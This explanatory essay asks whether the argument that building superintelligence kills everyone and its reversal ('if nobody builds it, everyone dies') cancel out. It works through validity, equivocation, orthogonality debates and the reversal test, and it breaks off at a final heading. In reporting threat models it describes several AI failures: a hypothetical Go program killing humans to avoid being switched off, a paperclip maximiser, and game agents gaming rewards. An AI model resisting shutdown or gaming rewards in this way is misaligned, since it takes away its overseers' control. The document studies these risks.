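# Do symmetric arguments for and against building superintelligence cancel out?

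## The argument against building superintelligence and its reversed version

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking. Chess programs beat every human player but are not superintelligent, because they cannot diagnose a rash or plan a wedding. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported a new demand for a ban from a member of the US Congress.

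People who want such a ban argue that superintelligence could kill everyone. Some of their opponents reply with a parallel argument that everyone will also die without superintelligence, from ageing, disease or some other catastrophe. They suggest that if the first argument is a good reason to stop, the second is a good reason to go on.

### The two arguments in numbered premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known case against building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Bostrom reverses the argument in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that one could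 "equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and adds that most people who ever lived are already dead.

A prediction alone does not tell anyone what to do. Written out in full, each argument also needs a claim about the alternative and a moral rule:

| | The argument against building | The reversed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone will die. | If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone will die. |
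| 2 | If nobody builds it that way, people will go on living. | If somebody builds it, people will go on living. |
| 3 | When one course ends in everyone's death and the other does not, people ought not to take the deadly one. | When one course ends in everyone's death and the other does not, people ought not to take the deadly one. |
| 4 | So nobody ought to build superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. | So people ought not to leave superintelligence unbuilt. |

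A reversed argument has the same form as the original, but a premise is changed so that it supports the opposite conclusion. For example, one parent might say that their daughter should not cycle to school because a car could kill her. The other might say that she should, because a childhood spent sitting in cars could eventually kill her too. "Reversing the premise" is a loose label for this move, with no known single source.

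The logical terms "valid" and "sound" are useful for examining both columns. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, "Every shop in this street closes on Sundays; the bakery is in this street; so the bakery closes on Sundays" is valid. If the bakery in fact opens on Sundays, the argument is still valid, but one of its premises is false, so it isn't sound.

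Most of the dispute about superintelligence concerns the first two lines. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction written independently of the book, gives a chain of reasons for the first line on the left. AI will not stop at human level, partly because a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep steering towards some outcome despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win. Developers cannot reliably choose that outcome, because they train systems on observable behaviour and have no dependable way to give one a particular aim. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with no humans able to interfere, so a superintelligence with the wrong aim would come into conflict with people and win.

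The book's thesis refers to current techniques, and that qualification belongs to the part of this chain about developers' control. MIRI expects that safer ways to build superintelligence exist in principle, and regards them as a long-term hope. Unlike the book's title, the conclusion on the left therefore leaves room for building superintelligence later by a better method.

Bostrom supports the first line on the right mostly with familiar facts. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. He adds that powerful technologies other than AI could cause a catastrophe, a risk he expects to grow. The second line is speculative. He thinks that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure all diseases, reverse ageing and help to prevent wars and engineered plagues.

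Bostrom's opening line denies that people will go on living if nobody builds superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's denies that they will if somebody does, at least with present methods. In their online answer *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that delay would lead to deaths if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They also argue that the sick have other hopes, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI tools for medicine and the preservation of brains for later revival. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and would count it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds.

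The two arguments are less symmetric than the table suggests, because "everyone will die" describes two different events. In the book, it means that the whole species dies at roughly the same time and leaves no descendants. Bostrom's sentence is nearly certain if it means that each person now alive will die at some point, most of them in old age, while children go on being born. Bostrom makes the two events comparable by counting only the interests of people who already exist, a choice he states openly. A reader who also counts future generations will not find the outcomes in the two opening lines equally bad.

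### Precaution and the baseline

The left-hand column contains an outright prediction of catastrophe. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in. Many people who want to stop or slow down believe something weaker. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares calls the death of everyone "the most likely outcome", and says the milder view that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction has become mainstream among AI researchers. MIRI also quotes two figures that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI, has given at different times: 10% within twenty years, and more than 50%.

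With a figure such as 10%, the argument becomes precautionary, meaning that it treats a possible catastrophe as reason enough to refrain from an act before the danger is proved. For example, a walker leaves an unfamiliar mushroom uneaten without proof that it is poisonous. Using such a figure changes the moral rule in the third line more than the forecast in the first. Hardly anybody objects to a rule against killing everyone. A rule against taking a 10% risk of killing everyone needs to specify what people should do when every option carries a comparable risk, even though it sounds almost as uncontroversial.

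Bostrom claims that people are in that position. Baseline risk is the danger that remains if nobody builds superintelligence. A householder who refuses to send anyone up a ladder to mend the roof prevents a fall, but the rain keeps coming in. If the householder counts only falls, leaving the roof alone seems harmless. Bostrom objects that opponents of superintelligence count risks this way, and he denies that the choice is between a "risk-free baseline" and a risky venture.

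Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, in which a player who puts down the gun is safe. The surgery may kill the patient, but without it, the small daily risk adds up. *AI's superintelligence gamble*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, similarly describes the real debate as "whether standing still is riskier".

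Choosing either the roulette or the surgery analogy settles much of the argument before anyone has offered a probability. The roulette analogy assumes a safe alternative and no prize. The surgery analogy assumes a fatal illness, an operation known to work on some patients, and a patient who takes the risk on their own behalf.

### Who uses the reversal, and for what

The accusation that caution about AI kills people is older than the book. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a pro-technology manifesto, which Fortune (2023) quoted as saying that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die whom a blocked AI could have saved is "a form of murder". A day later a second writer, also in Fortune (2023), reversed the claim by asking about the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end". Andreessen objected to any slowing of AI, and he also alleged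 wrongdoing. Bostrom's argument does not need that allegation, since a patient can be worse off without surgery even if nobody has murdered them.

Since then, more careful defenders have taken up the reversal, and they use it to support different conclusions. Bostrom uses the slogan to introduce calculations of how much risk people now alive should accept for the chance of a much longer life, and his advice concerns timing. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants faster AI development, largely because he expects it to bring quicker medical progress and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, repeats Bostrom's line almost word for word to oppose a pause, arguing that investment in AI depends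 on momentum, that a pause would break it, and that the chance might not return.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a call for an international treaty against superintelligence, swaps the premises most openly. It recommends replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the case for a ban. For instance, AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine against that virus, or against all such viruses. The essay extends the point to asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation. It also says that the saving version is much more plausible than the destroying one, an empirical claim that needs its own support.

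Sometimes the reversed argument defends a kind of AI that the original argument did not oppose. After Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) warned that patients would suffer from missed insights and late diagnoses. Its examples include a model that recognises heart attacks from electrical recordings and a tool that searches for free scanning appointments. Yudkowsky and Soares also want narrow medical AI to go ahead. The harm from slowing such tools counts against a ban on superintelligence only if the ban would slow them too.

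The slogan is also the title of a book, *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, credited to the chatbot Grok 4.2 and Sean Hastings. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* draws on the book and lets visitors compare a pause with open development. For the pause, it assumes that twelve secret laboratories each have a 38% chance of causing doom and that all of them must succeed for humanity to survive, which makes the chance of failure 1 − 0.62¹², or 99.7%. For open development, it assumes an 8% chance per laboratory and requires only one to succeed. The calculator is weak evidence because these starting values produce the contrast between the two scenarios.

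Each of these writers begins by saying that there is danger on both sides, but ends by favouring development, or at least opposing a halt to it. None of them claims that the two arguments cancel out, an idea that comes from the symmetry of the slogans.

### Four things the reversal may show

A person who answers "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" may mean one of several things, and often does not say which. The parents' disagreement about the bicycle is a useful comparison because it has the same structure but is much less heated.

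The reply may mean that the original argument is invalid. The second parent would then be objecting that "a car could kill her, so she should not cycle" is bad reasoning, even if a car really could kill her. To support this objection, the critic needs an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. The form must include any premise that the speaker took for granted. Traffic statistics and AI forecasts are irrelevant to this objection.

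It may instead mean that the rule behind the argument is unusable. "Never let her do anything that could kill her" forbids the bicycle, but also the car and the sofa. To show this about superintelligence, a critic has to state the rule that opponents of building it actually rely on, then apply it to every option with the same standard of proof. Small differences in wording can determine whether the rule forbids everything, because a rule against any possible catastrophe forbids far more than a rule against a likely one.

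The reversed argument may instead be meant to show that the person is biased. Perhaps the first parent is frightened of traffic and has never thought about exercise, though they could still be right about the road. Bias shows in how someone treats comparable evidence on the two sides, for example whether they demand proof of one danger but accept a bare possibility of the other. A supporter of superintelligence who wants proof that it would kill people, but needs none that it would cure ageing, is open to the same charge.

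The last possibility is that the reasons on the two sides have equal weight and cancel out. This is a claim about the particular dangers, whether roads and hearts or AI and ageing, and it takes the most evidence to support. We would need to know how likely each outcome is, how many people it would reach and how soon, what else could prevent it, and whether anybody could undo a mistake. Many people who accept that both dangers exist deny that they balance. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it, and thinks a society that stopped would probably not stay stopped for an extremely long time. Three weeks later, on the same forum, Wolajacy expected a pause to do nearly the opposite.

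## What a reversed argument shows about logic and about bias

A reversed argument has different premises from the original, so it cannot make the original invalid. Replying "you could just as well say the opposite" sometimes exposes a mistake, but less often than it seems to.

### Kinds of reversal

People reverse arguments in several different ways. Suppose someone says, "If we light the barbecue on the balcony, the flat will burn down. We ought not to do anything that burns down the flat. So we ought not to light it."

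A friend might object that the first premise is false because the balcony is bare concrete. If the friend is right, the argument is unsound but still valid.

Or the friend might take the inverse of the first premise. The inverse of "if B then D" is "if not B then not D", or here, "if we don't light the barbecue, the flat won't burn down". This doesn't follow from the original sentence, since bad wiring could still burn the flat down. People easily infer the inverse from a conditional because a warning usually suggests that those who heed it will be safe.

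The friend could also swap the act for its omission: "If we don't light the barbecue, we'll have to use that leaking gas stove, and the flat will burn down." Or they could swap the bad effect for a good one: "If we light the barbecue, the smoke will keep the wasps away." Either can be true alongside the original premise.

All these moves occur in the dispute about superintelligence. A critic who expects superintelligence to do what people want denies a premise. Bostrom's "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" replaces the act with its omission, and Persuasion's essay replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". The inverse of Yudkowsky and Soares's title is "if nobody builds it, not everyone dies". Bostrom's sentence denies that inverse, so it would correct the mistake of thinking that the title alone shows people would be safe without superintelligence. But in the full argument with numbered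 premises, the claim that people will go on living is a separate premise, so there Bostrom is disputing a forecast.

None of these moves makes a valid argument invalid. Each produces a second argument and leaves the first one's premises and conclusion unchanged. Adding the new premise to the old ones also keeps the original argument valid, because whatever followed from the old premises still follows from the larger set.

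New facts can outweigh everyday advice, because such advice isn't valid in the strict sense. "This pill lowers blood pressure, so take it" is reasonable until the doctor learns that the patient's kidneys are failing. A precautionary argument that starts from a 10% chance of catastrophe is similar, unless its moral rule specifies what to do at 10%. Facts about what will happen without superintelligence can therefore weaken the argument, even if nobody has found a logical error in it.

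### Two predictions that can both be true

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" and "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" sound like contradictory claims, but they are consistent. A groundsman can say "if it rains, the match is off" and also "if it doesn't rain, the match is off", because the council has closed the pitch. It will either rain or not, so the match is off. With B for "somebody builds superintelligence" and D for "everyone dies", the reasoning is:

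1. If B, then D.
2. If not B, then D.
3. Either B or not B.
4. So D.

To contradict the first slogan, a speaker would have to claim that people would survive even if somebody built superintelligence. Someone can accept both slogans without contradiction, but they must then believe that everyone will die whether or not anyone builds it.

A conflict arises only when we combine the slogans with a rule such as "never do what leads to everyone's death". Given the first slogan, the rule forbids building superintelligence, and given the second, it forbids leaving it unbuilt, so no permitted option remains. Both slogans can be true, but then nobody can obey the rule. A rule that covered acts but not omissions would avoid the conflict, because it would forbid only building. Its defender would then have to explain why letting everyone die is permissible when an act could save them.

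The moral rule in the earlier table of premises is more careful. It tells people to avoid the deadly course when the other course is not deadly, so it gives no instruction when both are. If we accept that rule, and use "everyone dies" in the same sense throughout, there are four possibilities:

| | If nobody builds it, people go on living | If nobody builds it, everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| If somebody builds it, everyone dies | The argument against building is sound | Neither argument is sound |
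| If somebody builds it, people go on living | Neither argument is sound | The reversed argument is sound |

Both arguments are valid, but they can't both be sound, and perhaps neither is. The table also shows that the slogan "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", if true, removes this particular reason for not building superintelligence but provides no reason to build it. Supporters of building it also need the claim that people will go on living if somebody does, which is the speculative part of Bostrom's case.

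The third line of the groundsman's reasoning, that everyone dies, doesn't follow even if both slogans are true. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction covers only present techniques, and Bostrom's slogan covers only a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. Neither covers a world in which people build it much later, by a safer method.

### Two meanings of "everyone dies"

Every nurse on a hospital ward goes home at some point each day, yet the ward always has a nurse on duty. If all the nurses went home at the same time, the patients would be alone. "Every nurse goes home" is true in both cases, so we can't conclude from it that the patients are ever left alone.

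"Everyone dies" has the same ambiguity. In Yudkowsky and Soares's title, it means that humanity ends suddenly, while Bostrom's sentence is close to certain only if it means that people die separately. Using one phrase in two senses in the same argument is called equivocation.

Once we separate the two senses, one slogan means that if somebody builds superintelligence, humanity ends suddenly and everyone now alive dies. The other means that if nobody builds it, everyone now alive dies one by one. Together they imply that everyone now alive will die, which most people believed before they had heard of superintelligence, but they don't imply that humanity will end.

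The conflict with the moral rule also changes. If the rule is "never do what ends humanity", the facts about ageing don't count against leaving superintelligence unbuilt, because ageing has never ended humanity. If the rule is "never take a course on which each person eventually dies", it forbids both options. But that rule is defective even apart from AI, because it would have forbidden every choice anyone has ever made, since nobody has yet had an option on which people didn't eventually die.

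A defender of the reversed argument can repair it in two ways. One is to claim that humanity will end suddenly without superintelligence, for instance through an engineered plague. Bostrom describes a growing risk from other technologies, but that is far short of "everyone dies".

The other repair is to replace the phrase with a single measure for both outcomes, such as the years of life that people now alive would lose. A woman of eighty who would otherwise have lived to ninety loses ten years if superintelligence kills her, and may lose centuries if nobody builds a superintelligence that could have cured ageing. Bostrom takes this approach, which avoids the equivocation but leaves out whatever makes the end of humanity worse than the same number of separate deaths. How much worse it is is a moral question that logic cannot settle.

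### When a parallel argument refutes

Some reversed arguments succeed as refutations. "All surgeons have degrees; Ann has a degree; so Ann is a surgeon" may sound plausible to someone in a hurry. "All cats are mammals; Rex is a mammal; so Rex is a cat" has the same form, but Rex is a dog, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A charge of invalidity requires this kind of counterexample. *Module 5*, a textbook chapter on reasoning by analogy, describes the method.

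The most famous parallel argument dates from the eleventh century, when the monk Anselm, later archbishop of Canterbury, offered a proof that God exists. He defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. He reasoned that even someone who denies that God exists understands those words, so God exists at least in that person's mind. But if God existed only in the mind, we could think of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality. That contradicts the definition, so God must exist in reality.

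Another monk, Gaunilo, replied in *An Answer to Anselm* with the example of a lost island that had "an inestimable wealth of all manner of riches and delicacies". An encyclopedia entry, *Gaunilo (fl. 11th century)*, explains how he copied Anselm's steps. We understand the words "that island than which no greater can be thought", so the island exists in our minds. If it existed only there, we could think of a greater island, one that also existed in reality. So the island must exist in reality.

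In *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, Speaks (2005) presents the reply as an argument about arguments. If Anselm's proof were sound, there would also be a sound proof that the greatest conceivable island exists. There is no such proof, so Anselm's isn't sound.

Gaunilo's reply shows that Anselm's argument contains a mistake but doesn't identify it. A reader can accept the reply and still not know whether the mistake is to treat understanding a phrase as a way for the thing to exist, to treat existing in reality as a way of being greater, or something else. Defenders can therefore look for a premise that is true in the original and false in the copy. Charles Hartshorne and Alvin Plantinga did this in the twentieth century, accepting that God is possible and denying that the island is. If a critic had identified Anselm's mistake directly, the objection would not have depended on the comparison between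 God and the island.

Gaunilo also didn't know his premises to be true in the way we know that Rex is a mammal. He needed only the weaker claim that anyone who accepts Anselm's premises has equally good reason to accept the ones about the island. A parallel argument of this kind refutes the original if it has the same form, its premises are as well supported, and its conclusion is unacceptable. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) adds that the method works because the flaw is easy to see in the parallel. When an argument claims only to make its conclusion probable, the comparison depends less on form and, as *Module 5* notes, more on content.

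The reversed argument about superintelligence has the same form as the original, but it is much less clear that its premises are as well supported. Mortality statistics very strongly support "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" if it means that each person will eventually die, but not at all if it means that everyone will die at once. "If somebody builds it, people will go on living" is a forecast about machines that don't exist, and so is the prediction that they would kill everyone.

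Nobody believed in Gaunilo's island, but some people would accept the reversed argument's conclusion. Barnett and wolajacy, whose essays favour faster development and oppose a pause, would accept something close to "people ought not to leave superintelligence unbuilt". This makes it hard for anyone who wants superintelligence to use the reversal to discredit their opponents' logic. If the form of the argument were faulty, their own argument for building it would have the same fault.

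A reversed argument can support a more modest point. Its conclusion is incompatible with the original's, so a person who found both sets of premises equally well supported would have to stop relying on either. Persuasion's swap comes closest to this when both sides start only from what AI "could" do, since it could destroy humanity and could also save it.

### A charge of invalidity against the standard argument

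A critic can also look for the faulty step directly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, tried to do this for the claim that AI endangers humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes their paper as one of very few scholarly works that develop an opposing case rigorously. They reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

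1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. A system with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens the existence of humanity.

The second line is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, and the thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

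Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise, they argue, intelligence is general and covers everything the human mind can do, only more so. In the second it is instrumental, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal the system has. If the word has two meanings, the argument is invalid, for the same reason as "A cold curry can be hot, and hot things warm the hands, so a cold curry can warm the hands", where "hot" first means spicy and then means high in temperature.

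Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would remove the ambiguity, but Müller and Cannon argue that it would also make one of the premises false. Human beings can think about their goals, decide that some are foolish or wrong, and change them. If "intelligence" always means general intelligence, a system that surpasses people at every kind of thinking should be able to do this too, so there are some goals it would not keep.

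Suppose instead that intelligence is instrumental throughout. A program that plays the board game Go better than any person is skilled at reaching its goal, but it endangers nobody because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as electricity supplies and human opponents. Müller and Cannon compare the first program to a foot soldier, who carries out an order well, and the dangerous one to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. They ask why a program that can widen its view that far wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go is worthwhile.

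Müller and Cannon illustrate the question with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. According to the standard argument, the program can work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He writes that a superintelligence could think about its goals but would rarely have a reason to change them. If the paperclip maker wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead, it would have to compare the two goals by its only standard, the number of paperclips. Protecting ecosystems would usually produce fewer paperclips, so thinking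 about its goal would lead it to keep that goal.

Häggström allows for odd exceptions. An even more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changed its goal, and promise to make a huge number of them if it did. The first AI would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

He also distinguishes between considering a thought and accepting it. The Go program can consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal", but it may not accept it, because "utility" for this program means only games of Go won. Being more intelligent does not make an agent accept more sentences. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese.

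Dung gives a shorter version of the reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The orthogonality thesis is about how intelligence relates to goals, whereas Müller and Cannon's objection is about how it relates to moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better papers on ethics than any philosopher and still not care what it ought to do. Dung compares this to human beings, who may revise many ambitions but do not talk themselves out of breathing or eating. He also points to reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding some results. Developers can train a capable system on almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended.

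Both replies depend on a claim about morality. Häggström admits that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and concludes that the possibility that they do lowers the risk without removing it. He also concedes that his defence is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of the kind these moral truths would upset.

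Dung thinks that even this combination would offer little protection. Some philosophers hold that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it. Dung takes this to be a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would conclude that it had never made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

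The replies seem to answer the charge of invalidity, because they use "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at reaching goals across a very wide range of situations. The remaining disagreement is about whether the second premise is true of a system that also understands ethics. Dung leaves part of this open. He doesn't know whether developers can train abilities as broad as a superintelligence's using any reward they like, or whether such abilities restrict the goals a system can have.

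*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk also exaggerate the danger by starting with the modest claim that a superintelligence can, in theory, have terrible goals, and then treating it as a stronger one. This objection is fair against anyone who predicts doom from the orthogonality thesis alone. But MIRI's case also includes the claim that developers have no dependable way to choose a system's goals, and whether that is true is an engineering question.

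Andreessen, whose manifesto also used the reversal, makes a cruder charge of inconsistency. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he argues that the warnings contradict themselves by imagining an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that bugs or blind rule-following would derail it. There is no contradiction if skill is separate from goals, because an AI could be very good at pursuing a worthless goal, just as a brilliant lawyer can win every case for a worthless cause.

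Müller and Cannon do not conclude that AI is safe. They warn that highly capable AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they acknowledge that they may have missed a sound argument. But their charge differs in kind from the reversal, because they point to a particular word and explain what goes wrong with it. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies" identifies no such flaw in the argument it opposes.

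### The reversal test and bias

An argument can be valid even if the person who makes it accepts the premises out of habit or fear. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) study one common source of error, status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California. Some had reliable power, and others had frequent cuts and lower rates. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable power preferred to keep their service, and only 6% chose the other group's. Of the customers with unreliable power, 58% preferred to keep their service, and only 6% chose the more reliable one. Each group seems to have liked its own arrangement largely because it was used to it.

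Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to look for status quo bias. It reverses the direction of a proposed change, not a premise. Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity. We ask them whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they say yes, they believe the present amount is better than a little more or a little less, and they should explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias.

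The reasoning is about probability. The last guest in a hotel room is unlikely to have left the shower tap at exactly the right temperature for the next one. Most settings are a little too hot or too cold, and turning the tap one way or the other would improve them. Someone who insists the tap is already perfect might be right, but they need some evidence.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people think that a safe treatment to raise everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, but few of them would welcome a treatment that lowered it. Those who reject both have to explain why the current level happens to be best.

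A second version, the double reversal test, deals with the objection that change itself is disruptive or risky. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would want it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were at the beginning unless they add fresh poison to the water. Bostrom and Ord argue that if adding it seems absurd, there is a strong initial case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. Someone who rejects the fresh poison has already taken the risks and disruption into account, since they have considered the final result and don't want to undo it.

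We can apply the first test to the speed of AI development by asking whether somewhat slower progress would be bad overall, and whether somewhat faster progress would be. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a slowdown, and Barnett would welcome an acceleration. Neither view implies that the present speed is best, so the test gives no reason to suspect status quo bias in either view. But under this test, someone who opposes both a pause and, say, large public subsidies to speed up the work has to explain why companies have ended up at the right speed.

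Such a person may have a good explanation, because changing speed is itself disruptive. Bostrom and Ord mention the reluctance of the United States to adopt the metric system, which may be reasonable even if metric units are better. AI companies have ordered chips and power for years ahead, and governments have written rules with the present pace in mind, so suddenly going faster or slower would waste some of that preparation. But the disruption would happen once, while the benefits of a better speed could last, so it justifies keeping the present speed only if the improvement would be small.

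Risk is another possible reason to oppose a change in either direction. Somebody might fear that slower development would let less careful developers take the lead, and that faster development would outpace safety research. Bostrom and Ord accept this defence in principle, but note that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, since a change could also turn out better than expected. The person has to argue that the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

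It would also help to identify a process that has adjusted the speed to a good level. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to ideal, because natural selection would have removed animals with a much worse ratio. Bostrom and Ord warn that natural selection favours reproduction, which isn't the same as a good life. Similarly, competition among AI companies may produce the speed that earns the most money, which could be far from the safest or most beneficial one.

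Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive might object to slowing down because patients would miss cures, and to speeding up because an accident could kill everyone. These objections are a reason to expect that the best speed lies somewhere between the extremes, but not that it is the current speed.

Other explanations do not require the present speed to be best. A person may think governments have no right either to stop the research or to make taxpayers pay for more of it. Bostrom and Ord's test covers only the consequences of a change, so it does not rule out such moral limits. Or a person may think slightly slower progress would be better, but every available way to slow it is harmful. Bostrom, who thinks some delay can be worthwhile, warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

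A critic could instead apply the test to the capability of AI systems. Many people who don't want superintelligence also wouldn't want to lose today's chatbots and medical tools, so the critic could ask whether they think today's level of AI is just right. They can answer that their view doesn't require this. They may want better medical tools and still oppose a system that could overpower humanity, just as a person may want a warmer shower but not boiling water. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value.

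The wording of a choice can also bias people's judgement, even if they have no preferred speed or level. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% preferred the certain option. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% preferred the gamble.

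Bostrom's slogan, "If nobody builds it, everyone dies," changes the wording of the AI debate in a similar way. It is easy to think of the cures that superintelligence might bring as a bonus people would forgo, but the slogan describes going without them as dying. A reader who suddenly takes those deaths more seriously may have given them too little weight before, or may be giving them too much now.

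Either side could be defending the status quo, depending on what the term means. Bostrom and Ord distinguish between the status quo as the present value of some quantity and as whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two are usually almost the same for human intelligence, but they differ for AI because companies keep making their systems more capable unless somebody stops them. Someone attached to the world as it is today may therefore want a ban, while someone attached to leaving things alone may oppose one, and each can accuse the other of status quo bias.

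## Arguments from possibility alone, and two tests for them

Persuasion's essay easily swaps "destroy humanity" for "save humanity" because both claims are only about what AI could do. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls arguments like these mere possibility arguments, because they draw a conclusion only from the fact that an act may have some effect.

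Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics feared that tiny self-copying machines might replace the human race, and enthusiasts hoped that other tiny machines would clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether either kind of machine was feasible, so nobody could give meaningful probabilities. Hansson noticed that each group saw how speculative the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of its own.

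The arguments come in two forms, where A is an act and B is a possible effect:

| | Negative form | Positive form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A can lead to B. | A can lead to B. |
| 2 | B ought not to happen. | B ought to happen. |
| 3 | So nobody ought to do A. | So somebody ought to do A. |

If A is building superintelligence, B might be everyone's death in the negative form and a cure for ageing in the positive form. Neither form is strictly valid. The negative form would need a further premise, such as "nobody ought to do anything that can lead to something bad", but that premise would forbid even ordinary acts such as boiling an egg.

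### Why people should heed some of these arguments and ignore most

A mere possibility argument can still be a good reason to act. Hansson imagines a visitor to a weapons factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Nobody has reason to believe it is, but Hansson thinks the visitor should heed the warning.

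He contrasts this with a warning that perhaps researchers should stop developing tiny devices that would carry drugs to a particular organ, because the devices might turn out to be poisonous after many years of use. This warning is much weaker because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, whereas pulling the trigger has no comparable benefit. People who compare superintelligence to Russian roulette treat it like the pistol, while Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery makes it more like the drug devices.

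Most mere possibility arguments deserve no attention, because people can invent as many as they like. Causes combine so unpredictably that almost any act could have a terrible result. If a woman cancels a dinner, she might offend a government minister and start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. But going to the dinner might also start such a quarrel. Hansson recommends leaving such possibilities out of a decision unless there is some reason to find them more credible for one option than for another.

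He warns of two fallacies. One is to consider only the possibilities that somebody has already mentioned, which are a small selection of those that exist. The other is to notice the possibilities that support one's own view and neglect the rest. Hansson adds in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that the selection is especially likely to be biased when rich or passionate groups have mobilised on only one side.

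People often respond to criticism of a mere possibility argument by making the argument more precise. In a dialogue Hansson invents, one speaker tells another to stop smoking because cigarettes can kill. The smoker answers that newspapers have said the same about eggs, meat and milk, and that nobody can give up everything. The first speaker replies that the dangers of those foods are uncertain, whereas about half of smokers die early because of smoking. The argument is now about a probability, so the smoker can no longer answer it by comparing cigarettes with eggs.

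Yudkowsky and Soares don't make a mere possibility argument either, because they predict that everyone will die and give reasons for expecting it. But many people who repeat their warning say only that AI "could kill us all", and many who reject it say only that AI "could cure cancer". Hansson's two tests are for arguments like these.

### The test of alternative effects

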